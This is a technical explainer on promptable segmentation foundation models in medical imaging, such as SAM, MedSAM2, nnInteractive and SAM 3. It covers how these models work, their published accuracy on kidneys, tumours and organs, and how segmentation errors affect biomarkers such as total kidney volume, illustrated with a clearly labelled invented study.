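# Promptable Segmentation Foundation Models in Medical Imaging and the Reliability of Biomarkers Measured with Them

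## How a scan becomes a measurement

Medical image segmentation is the marking of the parts of a scan that belong to a particular organ or lesion. Specialists did this by hand for decades, and software now does a growing share of it. A promptable segmentation foundation model (promptable model, for short) is a recent, broadly trained type of this software that outlines whatever a user indicates with a prompt, which can be a click, a box, a scribble, a rough outline or a phrase such as "left kidney". People often use the outline to calculate a measurement, such as the kidney's size, which can help a doctor judge how fast a disease will progress or help a trial show that a drug works.

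### Slices, voxels and masks

A CT scanner passes X-rays through the body from many directions, and a computer reconstructs how strongly each point inside absorbs them. An MRI scanner uses a strong magnet and radio waves to detect signals from hydrogen nuclei, mostly in water and fat. Both normally produce a 3D image as a stack of slices, which are 2D images of successive cross-sections. Each slice represents a slab of tissue, so each pixel represents a small box, perhaps a millimetre across and as deep as the slab is thick. This box is called a voxel and has a single brightness value.

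Voxels are often thicker than they are wide. CT slices can be a millimetre thick or less, but slices of three to five millimetres are common in abdominal MRI because thinner ones give a weaker signal and take longer to acquire. A thick voxel at the edge of a kidney may be half kidney and half fat, with a brightness between the two. Whoever draws the outline has to include or exclude the whole voxel. The problem is worst at the ends of an organ, where the tissue can taper away within one slice.

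A mask is the set of voxels that a person or model has marked as belonging to a structure. On a screen it usually appears as a coloured layer over the scan. Convention partly determines what belongs to the structure. In *Assessment of autosomal dominant polycystic kidney disease severity*, Koukoutegos, Oyen and colleagues (2026) counted cysts and working kidney tissue but left out the fat and the entry point of the vessels at the kidney's centre. Two careful readers who disagreed about whether to include that central region would get different volumes from the same scan.

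The volume itself takes one multiplication, the same one that *Deep Learning‐Based MRI Volumetry for Living Kidney Donor Assessment* describes for kidney donors:

volume = number of marked voxels × volume of one voxel

In a hypothetical MRI scan with pixels of 1.5 by 1.5 mm and slices 4 mm apart, one voxel has a volume of 1.5 × 1.5 × 4 = 9 mm³, or 0.009 mL. If the right kidney's mask contains 60,000 voxels and the left kidney's contains 58,000, their volumes are 540 mL and 522 mL, for a total of 1,062 mL.

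The third dimension of a voxel is the distance between the centres of neighbouring slices, which can differ from the slice thickness. Some MRI protocols, for example, leave gaps between slices. If a scanner images 4 mm slices with 1 mm gaps, the correct value is 5 mm. Entering 4 mm would underestimate every volume by 20%, and the error would not be visible in an image of the mask.

To compare two masks of the same structure, researchers usually compute the Dice score, which is twice the number of voxels that the masks share, divided by the sum of their sizes:

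Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The Dice score measures the overlap between two masks, A and B, as 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|), where |A| and |B| are the numbers of voxels in each mask and |A ∩ B| is the number in both. Identical masks score 1, and masks with no voxels in common score 0. If an expert marks 100 voxels, a model marks 90, and 85 voxels are in both masks, the score is 2 × 85 / (100 + 90), or about 0.89.

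The expert's outline is the reference mask in such a comparison, and it also has errors. In *Accelerating MRI Colon Volume Measurements*, Spicer, Lloyd-Brown and colleagues (2026) had two experts outline the colon on MRI and found that their model agreed with the experts better than the experts agreed with each other. A score below 1 may therefore reflect an error by the model, an error by the expert, or an edge that nobody can place exactly.

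### What the numbers are for

A quantitative imaging biomarker is a number measured from an image and used as an indicator of health, disease or response to treatment. Total kidney volume is a well-established example, used mainly in autosomal dominant polycystic kidney disease, an inherited disorder in which fluid-filled cysts grow in both kidneys and gradually destroy them. About half of patients reach kidney failure by the age of 60, according to *Autosomal Dominant Polycystic Kidney Disease* (Ong, Carriazo and colleagues, 2026). Blood tests of kidney function are poor at detecting early losses, but the kidneys grow from early on, by about 5% a year on average, so their size gives an earlier warning.

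KDIGO (2025), the international body that writes clinical guidelines for kidney disease, recommends classifying patients by total kidney volume with the Mayo Imaging Classification. The method divides the volume by the patient's height and calculates the steady yearly growth rate that would have produced the result, starting from an assumed 150 mL per metre at birth. Growth below 1.5% a year puts the patient in class 1A. Each further 1.5 percentage points moves the patient up a class, and anything above 6% is 1E. Ong and colleagues advise conservative care for 1A and 1B, and say that doctors should consider tolvaptan, a drug that slows the disease, from 1C upwards.

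Drug developers use total kidney volume both to select patients for trials and as a trial outcome. In *Qualification of Biomarker Total Kidney Volume*, the FDA, the US drug regulator, accepts baseline volume, together with age and kidney function, for selecting high-risk patients. It also asks for a validated and standardised protocol for acquiring and analysing the images. The PKD Foundation (2023), a patient organisation, reports that in 2018 the FDA designated total kidney volume a "reasonably likely surrogate endpoint", a stand-in result that can support accelerated approval before a trial has shown that patients keep their kidney function for longer. In 2025 the trade publication Drug Development & Delivery described a planned phase 3 trial of the drug farabursen that would use volume this way, with height-adjusted volume at 12 months as the early endpoint and kidney function at 24 months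 as the later one.

*Relationship between Total Kidney Volume and Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* (2026) presents a model that can help judge how much a drug must slow kidney growth to be worthwhile. For patients in classes 1C to 1E, it predicts that each percentage point off the yearly growth rate slows the loss of filtering capacity by 0.40 to 0.52 mL/min/1.73 m² per year. For the invented patient with a kidney volume of 1,062 mL, one percentage point is about 11 mL, or 1,200 of the kidneys' 118,000 voxels.

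The hippocampus, which lies deep in each side of the brain and is important for memory, shrinks faster in Alzheimer's disease than in normal ageing. Its volume on MRI can support a diagnosis, and trials use it to choose participants or track tissue loss. Each hippocampus is only about 3 mL, so a few misplaced voxels in the mask change its measured volume by a much larger percentage than they would a kidney's.

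Tumour volume helps oncologists judge whether a cancer is responding to treatment, and in radiotherapy the tumour's outline matters as much as its volume. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (Buchner, Osuala and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of cancer patients receive radiotherapy at some point, and that planners aim the dose using outlines of the tumour and the organs around it. The edge of a tumour is often more ambiguous than that of a healthy organ.

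Researchers measure the thickness of knee cartilage in studies of osteoarthritis, including trials of treatments meant to slow cartilage loss. Software calculates the thickness from the mask as the distance between the bone side and the joint side of the cartilage. The cartilage is only a few millimetres thick and typically thins by a few hundredths of a millimetre a year. That change is much smaller than the width of a voxel, so researchers have to average over many points to detect it.

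### From hand drawing to prompts

To outline an organ by hand, a reader traces its edge on every slice that contains it. A polycystic kidney 17 cm long, scanned in slices 4 mm apart that run across the body, needs about 43 tracings. Tracing takes 15 to 45 minutes per kidney, according to studies in a systematic review by Colliander, Tupper and colleagues (2025), *Are Image-Based Deep Learning Algorithms of Kidney Volume … Ready for Clinical Deployment?* A common, quicker method treats the kidney as an ellipsoid and multiplies length, width and depth by π/6, but it is less accurate for kidneys distorted by cysts. Early software used simple rules, such as grouping neighbouring pixels of similar brightness, which Noh and Lee (2025), in *A narrative review of foundation models for medical image segmentation*, call labour-intensive and sensitive to variation. Next came atlas methods, in which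 software warps an expert-labelled scan to fit the new patient's scan, then carries the labels across. These methods work well where people's anatomy is alike, but badly around large tumours or after surgery.

Neural networks, especially a design called U-Net, changed this from the mid-2010s. nnU-Net, a framework that configures such a network for whatever dataset a researcher supplies, followed in 2021 and became the standard starting point. TotalSegmentator, which builds on nnU-Net, outlines 104 structures in CT scans with a mean Dice score of 0.943. An MRI version covers 80 structures, according to RSNA's *Researchers Develop AI Model to Automatically Segment MRI Images* (2025). These models are task-specific: each outlines a fixed list of structures and takes no prompt. They can still outline a listed organ poorly when it is diseased. When Koukoutegos and colleagues ran TotalSegmentator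 on 60 CT scans of polycystic kidneys, its median Dice score was 0.45.

Promptable models segment what the user indicates instead of a fixed list of structures. Programs such as ITK-SNAP and 3D Slicer have long let users start an outline with a few marks, but these classical tools often struggle where contrast is low (Esmaeili, Borges and colleagues, 2025, *A methodology for clinically driven interactive segmentation evaluation*). In 2023 Meta released the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which was trained on 11 million general images and could outline kinds of objects absent from its training data when given a point or a box. Medical researchers soon adapted it. MedSAM is SAM trained further on more than 1.5 million medical image-mask pairs, but it works on one slice at a time and needs a box on each. Later models handle the whole volume. nnInteractive, from 2025, takes points, boxes, scribbles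 and lassos in 3D, and VoxTell takes written descriptions.

### A study of polycystic kidneys

Suppose a hospital group wants to measure total kidney volume in 300 adults with polycystic kidney disease, each with one MRI scan at enrolment and another a year later. This study and all its numbers are invented, but the situation is ordinary. In the European Society of Radiology's *Research Presentation Session*, Jaiswal and colleagues from Cologne described trying a promptable model on 102 MRI scans of 50 such patients. In the invented study, a specialist would have to trace 1,200 kidneys by hand, which would take 300 to 900 hours at 15 to 45 minutes each. Prompting a model would take a small fraction of that time.

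One of the 300 patients is 46 years old and 1.70 m tall, with a total kidney volume of 1,062 mL. The height-adjusted volume is 625 mL per metre, which corresponds to growth of 3.15% a year. That puts the patient in class 1C, where a doctor would discuss tolvaptan. Suppose the model places the edge of both kidneys 1.5 mm, or one pixel, too far in. For kidneys of this size and shape, that error lowers the measured volume by about 9%, to about 966 mL. The implied growth falls to 2.9% a year, which moves the patient to class 1B, where conservative care is the default. The mask would still look fine on the screen, and its Dice score against a perfect outline would be 0.95.

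A mask can look right and still give a wrong measurement, so the practical question is when a volume from a promptable model is good enough for the decision or statistic that depends on it.

The problem also occurs in real patients. Koukoutegos and colleagues trained their own task-specific model on polycystic kidneys and tested it on 28 patients from another hospital. The mean Dice score was 0.96, but the volume error averaged 8.1% with a standard deviation of 29.9 percentage points, which suggests large errors on a few scans. On 60 scans from their own hospital, the model put four in a Mayo class one step too high and one in a class too low because it missed a piece of kidney lying against the liver. A single radiologist drew the reference masks under a senior colleague's supervision, with no second independent reading, so some of the disagreement may come from errors in the reference.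 Colliander and colleagues found a similar pattern in the wider literature. Their pooled Dice score for deep learning on polycystic kidneys was 0.953, and among the studies in which the model's volumes differed from the reference, 47% overestimated and 31% underestimated.

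## How promptable models work and how to choose one

The errors in a measured volume depend partly on how the model turns a prompt into a mask. Some models outline one slice at a time, some carry an outline from slice to slice, and others process a 3D block of the scan at once. All are neural networks, long chains of calculations with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train a network by changing its weights until its output resembles a set of example masks.

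### One slice at a time: SAM

*Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) describes SAM, which is built from three networks. SAM first rescales a picture so that its longer side is 1,024 pixels. The largest network, the image encoder, then converts the picture into an embedding, a grid of 64 × 64 cells with 256 numbers in each. In the invented kidney study, a slice of 256 × 256 pixels would be 384 mm across, so each cell covers 6 mm of the patient in each direction. The 256 numbers retain some detail from within the cell, but the later stages have to reconstruct the exact edge of the kidney from them.

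The prompt encoder converts the user's prompt into lists of numbers. A click becomes a code for its position combined with a code for whether it marks the object or the background. A box becomes the codes of two opposite corners. If the prompt is a rough mask, SAM shrinks it to the same grid as the image embedding and adds the two together.

The mask decoder then combines prompt and embedding. Through a calculation called attention, the prompt draws on the parts of the image most relevant to it, and the embedding takes up information from the prompt. The decoder enlarges the grid to 256 × 256 cells and gives every cell a score:

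s = w · f

Here f is a list of 32 numbers that describes the cell, and w is a list of 32 numbers that the decoder computes for the object. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the score s. The formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) converts the score into a probability, and the mask contains every cell with s above 0 (p above 0.5). The image encoder runs once per picture. The other two networks take about 50 milliseconds per prompt in a web browser, so the user sees the effect of each click almost at once.

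The cut-off affects the measured volume because lowering it can only add cells to the mask and raising it can only remove them. When Mintun and colleagues generated training masks automatically, they kept a mask only if cut-offs of −1 and +1 (probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73) gave masks with an IoU of at least 0.95. IoU (intersection over union) is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in either. Since the stricter mask always lies inside the looser one, their areas could still differ by 5%, about a year's average growth for polycystic kidneys. A study that used different cut-offs for the first and second scans could therefore add or hide about a year of apparent growth, even if its masks passed this test.

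A single click can also be ambiguous, since someone who clicks on a cyst may want the cyst or the whole kidney. For a single click, SAM produces three candidate masks, which often correspond to a whole object, a part and a smaller part, and estimates each mask's IoU with the object it covers. By default the software returns the mask with the highest estimate. A high estimate means that the mask is likely to fit some object well, but that object may not be the one the user meant, so a neatly outlined cyst could outrank the kidney around it. With more than one prompt, SAM returns a single mask because ambiguity is much rarer.

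Corrections work because the developers simulated them in training. Mintun and colleagues started each training example with a point or a slightly inaccurate box, compared SAM's mask with the reference mask, and placed the next point somewhere in the region that SAM got wrong. They repeated this for eight points. Most later interactive models learned from simulated users in a similar way.

### Carrying an outline from slice to slice

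On a 3D scan, SAM and MedSAM process each slice without information from its neighbours. MedSAM would need 43 boxes for a kidney that spans 43 slices, and about 52,000 for the 1,200 kidneys in the invented study if all were that long. The outlines can also jump from one slice to the next, although a kidney has a smooth surface.

SAM 2 reduces this work. Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues (2024) designed it for video, and medical researchers apply it to scans by treating the slices as frames. The user prompts one slice, and the model outlines the structure there much as SAM would. A small network then compresses this mask and the slice's embedding into a "memory". Before outlining the next slice, the model uses attention to combine that slice's embedding with the stored memories, so the decoder can find the same structure without a new prompt. The new mask and its slice's embedding are then compressed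 into another memory, and the process continues to the end of the organ. The software starts from the middle slice and does this once upwards and once downwards.

SAM 2's memory holds a limited number of recent slices and, separately, slices that the user has prompted. A user who finds a mistake can click on any slice to correct it, and SAM 2 applies the correction to the slices it processes next. Unlike SAM, SAM 2 also estimates whether the object is present in each slice. This estimate handles objects that disappear behind others in video, and in a scan it determines where the kidney ends at the top and bottom, unless a person marks those limits.

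A person can set those limits in MedSAM2, a medical version of SAM 2. In *MedSAM2* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025), annotators drew a box on the middle slice of a tumour or other lesion, corrected the resulting outline, and marked the top and bottom slices. The model then filled in the slices between, and the annotators corrected the 3D mask. Marking the ends takes little effort and helps prevent lost volume. If a kidney is shaped like an ellipsoid and spans 43 slices, stopping two slices early at each end loses about 1% of its volume, and stopping four slices early at each end loses about 5%.

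The main weakness of propagation is that mistakes carry forward. If the outline of the right kidney leaks into the liver on one slice, the memory of that slice records some liver as kidney, which makes a leak on the next slice more likely. Gong, Su and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAMI3D-DW* that a user may still have to inspect and correct many slices because of such accumulated errors.

Two models from 2026 are designed to limit this drift. *UniPro* (Guo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the first outlined slice as a permanent reference, together with the four most recent slices. SAM 2 can also retain the prompted slice, so the larger change is probably in the training. During training, UniPro propagates an outline forwards through eight slices and then back to the start, and is penalised if the returning outline no longer matches the reference mask. It is also penalised for differences between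 the stacked outlines and the reference in 3D. Users can start UniPro with clicks, with the name of a structure it has learned, or with an example outlined in another patient.

*SAMRI-3D* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) addresses the limited memory. An MRI scan has at most a couple of hundred slices, so the model can summarise all of them in 16 short lists of numbers and use this summary at every slice. An extra network, present only during training, uses the summary to reconstruct each point's distance from the structure's edge, which pushes the summary to encode shape. Adding the summary helped only a little, and most of the improvement over SAM 2 came from fine-tuning on MRI. Only 60 of the 10,392 scans in the collection come from its one abdominal dataset, so the paper provides little evidence for using the model in a kidney study.

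### Working on the volume at once

A 3D model analyses the slices together, so it can use the kidney's shape in all three directions when an edge is faint on one slice. *nnInteractive* (Isensee, Rokuss and colleagues, 2025) does this with a U-Net-type network. SAM adds the prompt only after it has reduced the image to a coarse embedding, whereas nnInteractive feeds prompts into the network alongside the scan, as extra image channels at full resolution. One pair of channels holds points, another scribbles, and a third boxes and lassos (loose freehand loops). Each pair has one channel for "include this" and one for "leave this out". The network also receives its own previous mask. Every new prompt weakens the earlier ones by 10%, so a first click has about 59% of its original strength after five corrections.

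This design needs more computation because the whole network runs again after each prompt, but it uses less than 10 GB of graphics memory. The user draws on a single slice in any orientation and gets a mask of the entire structure. This saves a lot of work, but it also means that a correction can alter the mask elsewhere, as *TriSegAgent* (2026) points out. For example, fixing a leak near the liver may change the lower end of the kidney, which the user had already checked.

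The network handles a block of 192 × 192 × 192 voxels. If the mask reaches the border of the block, the software widens the field of view by a factor of 1.5 and tries again, up to four times the original width. A wider view needs coarser voxels to fit into the same block, so the software then enlarges the coarse mask and refines it piece by piece at full resolution. A kidney in the invented MRI study fits into one block. On a CT scan with 1 mm voxels, a polycystic kidney 25 cm long spans 250 voxels, so it needs one widening. Isensee, Ulrich Harsy and colleagues (2026) report in *nnInteractive Agent*, where AI agents place the prompts, that the model is most accurate when the structure fits into one block or needs little widening.

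*SAM-Med3D* (2023) describes a model closer to SAM that takes a few clicks in the volume as its prompt. It compresses each crop of 128 × 128 × 128 voxels into a coarse embedding before using the prompt. At 1 mm spacing, each side of a crop covers 12.8 cm, which is shorter than many polycystic kidneys. For these kidneys, the software must either slide the crop along the organ, which can leave seams between crops, or resample the scan to larger voxels, which blurs the edge that determines the volume.

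SAMI3D-DW, from the company Deepwise, also turns points or a 2D box into a 3D mask. Gong and colleagues trained it on 115,000 volumes from the company's own collection, after radiologists had screened out datasets with poor outlines, but they have not disclosed its architecture. Outsiders can test its output but cannot tell how it handles a large organ or combines successive prompts. This is a disadvantage for a research group that has to describe and repeat its measurement for years.

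MEOW raises a different problem because its results can change with use. *MEOW* (Winter, Wimmer and colleagues, 2026) takes an existing network, leaves its weights unchanged, and attaches a memory of earlier scans and masks. To outline a new structure, MEOW looks for similar places in the user's clicks and in that memory. Users can add finished masks to the memory, including MEOW's own, and can remove them. *BrainIAC* (2026) presents a model for brain lesions that also adapts during use. Adapting may save effort as a project goes on, but the 300th patient's scan would not be processed in the same way as the first. If the follow-up scans come last, the change could look like kidney growth. A study could avoid this by building the memory on a few practice scans, then keeping it fixed while measuring every scan in the study.

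### Prompting with a phrase

SAM 3 (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) can find a structure from its name. The user types a short noun phrase, draws a box around an example, or does both, and the model outlines every matching object. One part of the network proposes candidates and scores how well each one matches. A separate part estimates whether the thing described is in the picture at all, and the final score is the product of the two. In an invented example, a match score of 0.8 and a presence estimate of 0.9 give a final score of 0.72. With a presence estimate of 0.3, the final score falls to 0.24, and the model may return nothing. An empty mask gives a volume of 0 mL, which is easy to notice.

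For video, SAM 3 adds a tracker with a memory like SAM 2's. The model periodically replaces the tracker's mask with a confident new detection, which limits the drift described above. Meta's *SAM 3.1* update lets several objects share one memory, which speeds up tracking but does not change the kinds of prompt it accepts.

Text prompts are a poor way to specify a boundary. Carion and colleagues note that it is unclear whether "mirror" includes the frame. It is similarly unclear whether "kidney" includes the fat and vessels at its centre. SAM 3 accepts only a noun with simple modifiers, so a user cannot type out the study's measurement protocol. However, a single phrase can prompt the model to find many lesions at once. *Adapting Segment Anything Model 3 for Concept-Driven Lesion Segmentation in Medical Images* (2026) tests this on several organs, using the word "lesion" or an example box as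 the prompt.

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAM3*, fine-tuned SAM 3 with medical phrases of up to three words. A phrase alone still worked poorly, with a Dice score of 0.27 for breast tumours, compared with 0.78 when they added a reference prompt (a box computed from the reference mask). They fine-tuned only on 2D images, which were breast ultrasound, endoscopy, and photographs of the retina and skin. None of these is CT or MRI, so MedSAM3 is unproven for measuring kidneys.

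VoxTell produces a 3D mask directly and accepts prompts ranging from organ names to descriptions from radiology reports (*VoxTell*, 2025). It is better suited to measuring volume than the slice-based phrase models, provided the request is close to something in its training data.

### What medical training changes

Fine-tuning usually changes the weights but not the mechanism. SAM was trained on photographs, where objects tend to have clear edges and colours. In a scan, the kidney and the liver may have almost the same brightness where they touch. Fine-tuning on medical masks trains the network to recognise the faint patterns that mark a border. The network also learns the annotators' habits, including whether they counted the centre of the kidney as part of the organ.

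The training sets are large but uneven. MedSAM was trained on 1.5 million 2D image-mask pairs. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned MedSAM2 on about 455,000 3D image-mask pairs, of which 363,161 were CT, 77,154 MRI and 14,818 PET (scans that show the uptake of a radioactive tracer), plus about 76,000 frames from ultrasound and endoscopy videos. Isensee and colleagues trained nnInteractive on 64,518 volumes with 717,148 marked objects, without starting from SAM's weights. These totals are hard to compare because one scan can supply many masks, and they don't show how many polycystic kidneys were in each model's training data.

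Developers also choose which parts of a model to fine-tune. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned all of MedSAM2, updating the image encoder in smaller steps to preserve what it had already learned. Wang and colleagues froze SAMRI-3D's image encoder and trained only the mask decoder and memory components. They could then compute each slice's embedding once and reuse it, which takes much less computation and may suit a hospital with modest hardware.

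Isensee and colleagues deliberately kept conflicting conventions in nnInteractive's training data. Some liver masks include the tumours and others leave them out, so the user's prompts have to determine which convention applies. This is useful for a study with an unusual definition of the kidney, but two users who prompt differently can get different volumes from the same scan.

### When a task-specific model is the better choice

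A task-specific model's training masks determine what it outlines and where it places the edge. Buchner and colleagues explain that nnU-Net automatically sets the block size, network depth and training schedule. Because a task-specific model takes no prompt, differences between users cannot affect the mask unless someone corrects it afterwards. The same scan and software version should give the same volume every time.

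If a task-specific model has been validated for the organ, the disease and the type of scan, a study that needs volumes should normally use it instead of a promptable model. All three conditions matter. In the tests by Koukoutegos and colleagues, TotalSegmentator segmented polycystic kidneys poorly, and even a model trained on the disease seems to have made large errors on a few scans from another hospital. A group with MRI scans from its own scanner would have to test any such model on some of those scans first.

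Promptable models make most sense when no suitable model exists, when the target is irregular or rare, as many tumours are, or when a project has too few scans to justify training. They can also help build a specialised model by speeding up annotation. Ma and colleagues found that annotators took an average of 526 seconds to outline a lesion in CT scans by hand and 289 seconds with MedSAM2. Fine-tuning the model twice, each time on the lesions finished so far, cut the time to 74 seconds and accounted for nearly half of the total saving.

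The invented study has 600 scans, enough to make this approach worthwhile. The group could outline perhaps 60 of them with nnInteractive, have a specialist correct every slice, train an nnU-Net on the corrected masks, and run it on the rest. The risk is that the nnU-Net learns any errors the specialist misses, which then affect every scan. Whichever approach it takes, the group should use the same model, version and cut-off for both of a patient's scans.

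The table compares the options for measuring a volume. The prompt counts assume the invented scan, in which each of the two kidneys spans 43 slices.

| Type of model | Prompt needed | 2D or 3D | Effort per scan | For, when the aim is a volume | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific (TotalSegmentator, an nnU-Net trained on the disease) | None | 3D | Checking only, once the model exists | No variation from prompts; one fixed definition of the organ; the first choice if validated for the organ, disease and scan type | Outlines only the structures it was trained on; can fail on diseased organs; a new target needs new training |
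| Slice by slice (SAM, MedSAM) | Point or box on every slice; MedSAM needs a box | 2D | About 86 boxes, plus checking | User controls every slice, including the ends | Slow; outlines can jump between slices; every box is a source of variation |
| Slice-to-slice propagation (SAM 2, MedSAM2, SAMRI-3D, UniPro) | Usually a box or clicks on one slice | 2D slices linked by a memory | Two boxes, four end slices if the user marks them, plus corrections | Few prompts; user can correct any slice | Errors carry forward, so slices far from the prompt need the closest check |
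| 3D with spatial prompts (nnInteractive, SAMI3D-DW, SAM-Med3D) | Points; also boxes in SAMI3D-DW, and boxes, scribbles or lassos in nnInteractive | 3D | A few prompts per kidney, plus a check of the whole mask after each correction | Uses shape in all directions; nnInteractive can follow the study's own definition of the organ | A correction can change parts that were right; very large organs need coarser voxels or several crops |
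| Phrase (SAM 3, MedSAM3, VoxTell) | A few words; an example box in SAM 3 and MedSAM3 | 2D slices or video; VoxTell is 3D | Almost none beyond checking | The same phrase for every scan removes variation between users | Can return nothing or the wrong structure; words do not fix the edge |
| Adapts during use (MEOW) | Clicks or brush strokes | 3D | Clicks, perhaps fewer as the memory grows | Can improve on an unusual structure without retraining | Early and late scans get different treatment unless the group fixes the memory first |

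## How accurate the models are on medical images

Since 2025, several research groups have run published promptable models on medical scans and compared the models' masks with expert outlines. Given good prompts, the models often reach Dice scores between 0.8 and 0.9 on large organs and well-defined tumours. Scores on very thin vessels stay below 0.3. Most of the studies that report the spread of scores include a few scans on which a usually accurate model failed almost completely. A few such failures can distort a measurement more than a slightly low average score would.

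### Polycystic kidneys and prostates

Jaiswal and colleagues in Cologne ran the test closest to the invented kidney study, and presented it in *The segmentation evolution continues*, a session at the European Society of Radiology's congress. They compared nnInteractive with the MRI version of TotalSegmentator, without further training either model, on 102 MRI scans of 50 patients with polycystic kidney disease and one scan each from 40 patients with prostate cancer. For nnInteractive, they placed one 2D box around each kidney or prostate and randomly enlarged it, so it fit more loosely than a perfect box.

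On the kidneys, nnInteractive had a mean Dice score of 0.78, with a standard deviation of 0.17 and a range from 0.09 to 0.97. TotalSegmentator had a mean of 0.32, a standard deviation of 0.28 and a range from 0.03 to 0.90. TotalSegmentator did better on the prostates, with a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.03, compared with 0.80 and 0.14 for nnInteractive. The lowest prostate scores were 0.74 for TotalSegmentator and 0.31 for nnInteractive.

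Cysts change the kidney's shape and appearance so much that a model trained to recognise kidneys often misses most of the organ. A box prompt gives nnInteractive the organ's location, so it can follow the edge of an object unlike those in its training data. Prostates look much the same from one patient to the next but often have no clear border, so a model that has learned where the border usually runs has the advantage.

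A Dice score of 0.78 is poor for measuring kidney volume. A mask with that score could have exactly the right volume by luck, but it could also be 36% too small or 56% too large. But this is the score after a single box, and a real user would keep adding prompts until the outline looked right. The Cologne result therefore doesn't measure how good the corrected masks would be.

### Tumours and other lesions

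Tumours vary more than organs, so they are a harder test of a general model. *GTV segmentation in MRI guided radiotherapy with promptable foundation models* (Blöcker, Delopoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested SAM 2, MedSAM2 and nnInteractive, without fine-tuning, on tumours in the lung, pelvis, liver, pancreas and elsewhere in the abdomen. The dataset had 631 tumours from 552 patients treated on machines that combine an MRI scanner with a radiotherapy beam. The researchers set aside 15 tumours for choosing settings and tested the models on the rest. The reference masks were the outlines clinicians had used for treatment, and the researchers computed every prompt from these masks.

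The table gives the median Dice score for four of the six kinds of prompt. The figures in brackets give the range of scores for the middle half of the tumours.

| Reference prompt | nnInteractive | MedSAM2 | SAM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline on three perpendicular slices | 0.85 (0.80–0.89) | 0.82 (0.75–0.86) | 0.76 (0.62–0.85) |
| Outline on one slice | 0.76 (0.68–0.83) | 0.69 (0.55–0.79) | 0.42 (0.18–0.68) |
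| Box on one slice | 0.73 (0.61–0.82) | 0.67 (0.53–0.78) | 0.40 (0.16–0.66) |
| One point | 0.65 (0.43–0.76) | 0.58 (0.38–0.71) | 0.13 (0.01–0.55) |

SAM 2 did badly from a single slice because its masks extended too far beyond the tumour. When prompted with the expert's outline of the middle slice, it produced masks that covered a median of 88% of the tumour, but a median of 71% of each mask lay outside it. MedSAM2 has the same basic design, and with the same prompt a median of 23% of each mask lay outside the tumour. The improvement apparently came from training on medical scans. *Independent Benchmarking of Prompt-Based Medical Segmentation Models* also reports, across a range of CT and MRI tasks, that models without a 3D design need a lot of guidance and tend to mark too much or too little.

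Even the best combination, nnInteractive with three outlines, varied by site, with median scores from 0.80 in the pancreas to 0.88 in the pelvis. Blöcker and colleagues found that the most common failure was a mask that followed a neighbouring structure with stronger contrast than the tumour. Some combinations of SAM 2 or MedSAM2 with a prompt returned no mask for a few small or complicated tumours. The researchers advise against using any of the models unsupervised. They judged their best results comparable to those of specialised tumour models, but they took those models' scores from publications that used other scans.

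*Adapting Segment Anything Model 3 for Concept-Driven Lesion Segmentation in Medical Images* (Xu, Udupa and colleagues) compares SAM 3 with SAM 2 on 13 lesion datasets, including CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy and close-up photographs of skin. The box prompt for each lesion on each slice was the tightest box that fit around the reference mask. SAM 3 had the higher mean Dice score on ten datasets, usually by 0.01 to 0.05. Its mean scores ranged from 0.78 on a mixed set of brain tumours to 0.95 on bowel polyps, but the paper gives no measure of spread around these means.

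Those scores overstate accuracy because the box prompts contain much of the answer. If a lesion were a perfect circle on every slice, marking every pixel in its tight box would give a Dice score of 0.88 without using the image. SAM 3 exceeded that score on only three of the 13 datasets, although filling in the boxes would score lower on real lesions, which are irregular. The boxes also identified which slices contained the lesion, which is one of the harder things to get right in practice.

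Xu and colleagues then replaced the box with the word "lesion". The Dice score fell to 0.62 on lung tumours, 0.09 on kidney tumours, 0.04 on pancreatic tumours and below 0.01 on brain metastases. When they combined the word with a box around one example on each slice, the scores recovered to 0.87, 0.91, 0.85 and 0.77. The word alone therefore works very poorly for most of these targets, at least in the original SAM 3.

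Results were less favourable for head and neck cancer. *Is segmentation solved?*, a 2026 paper, compares five models on primary tumours and on lymph nodes to which the cancer had spread. SAM, MedSAM and nnInteractive took boxes as prompts, while UniverSeg and SegGPT are few-shot models, which take a handful of example images with finished masks. MedSAM was best on the primary tumours and SAM was slightly ahead on the lymph nodes. Accuracy dropped notably as the researchers enlarged the boxes step by step to twice their tightest size. UniverSeg improved with more examples and SegGPT did not, but both had low mean Dice scores throughout. Ordinary networks trained for this cancer were more stable than any of the five.

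The most favourable lesion results come from a model's own developers, so they deserve more caution. *LesionLocator*, by Rokuss, Kirchhoff and colleagues, presents a 3D network that outlines a lesion from a click or a box. On six datasets kept out of its training, the network had a mean Dice score of 0.80 with one point per lesion, compared with 0.74 for the best competing model. With a 3D box, it scored 0.83, compared with 0.69 for SAM 2.

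Rokuss and colleagues describe LesionLocator's accuracy as human-level because Dice scores between experts' outlines of the same lesion are typically 0.76 to 0.85. Those figures come from other studies with other scans, so they are only a rough guide. The researchers also measured how much of the surfaces of the predicted and reference masks lay within 2 mm of each other. For primary liver cancer, LesionLocator's Dice score was 0.86, but only 60% of the surface was within 2 mm. A mask of a large tumour can have a high Dice score even when much of its edge is in the wrong place.

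### Why some targets are harder than others

Across these studies, large and compact targets with clear borders go well, and small, thin, branching, faint or diseased ones go badly. Yamagishi, Hanaoka and colleagues (2025), in *Using Segment Anything Model 2 for Zero-Shot 3D Segmentation of Abdominal Organs*, measured much of this pattern with one model and one kind of scan. They ran SAM 2 on 123 CT scans, placing five points inside the organ and five just outside it on a single slice. They tried three starting slices for each organ, and these are the best means:

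| Organ | Mean Dice score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Spleen | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| Left kidney | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Right kidney | 0.86 | 0.19 to 0.21 |
| Liver | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| Gallbladder | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Pancreas | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Left adrenal gland | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Right adrenal gland | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Size and Dice score had a rank correlation of about 0.7. Size does not fully explain the scores, since the liver had more than six times as many voxels as the spleen and still scored lower. This may be because the liver's outline changes a good deal from slice to slice and it touches several organs of similar brightness.

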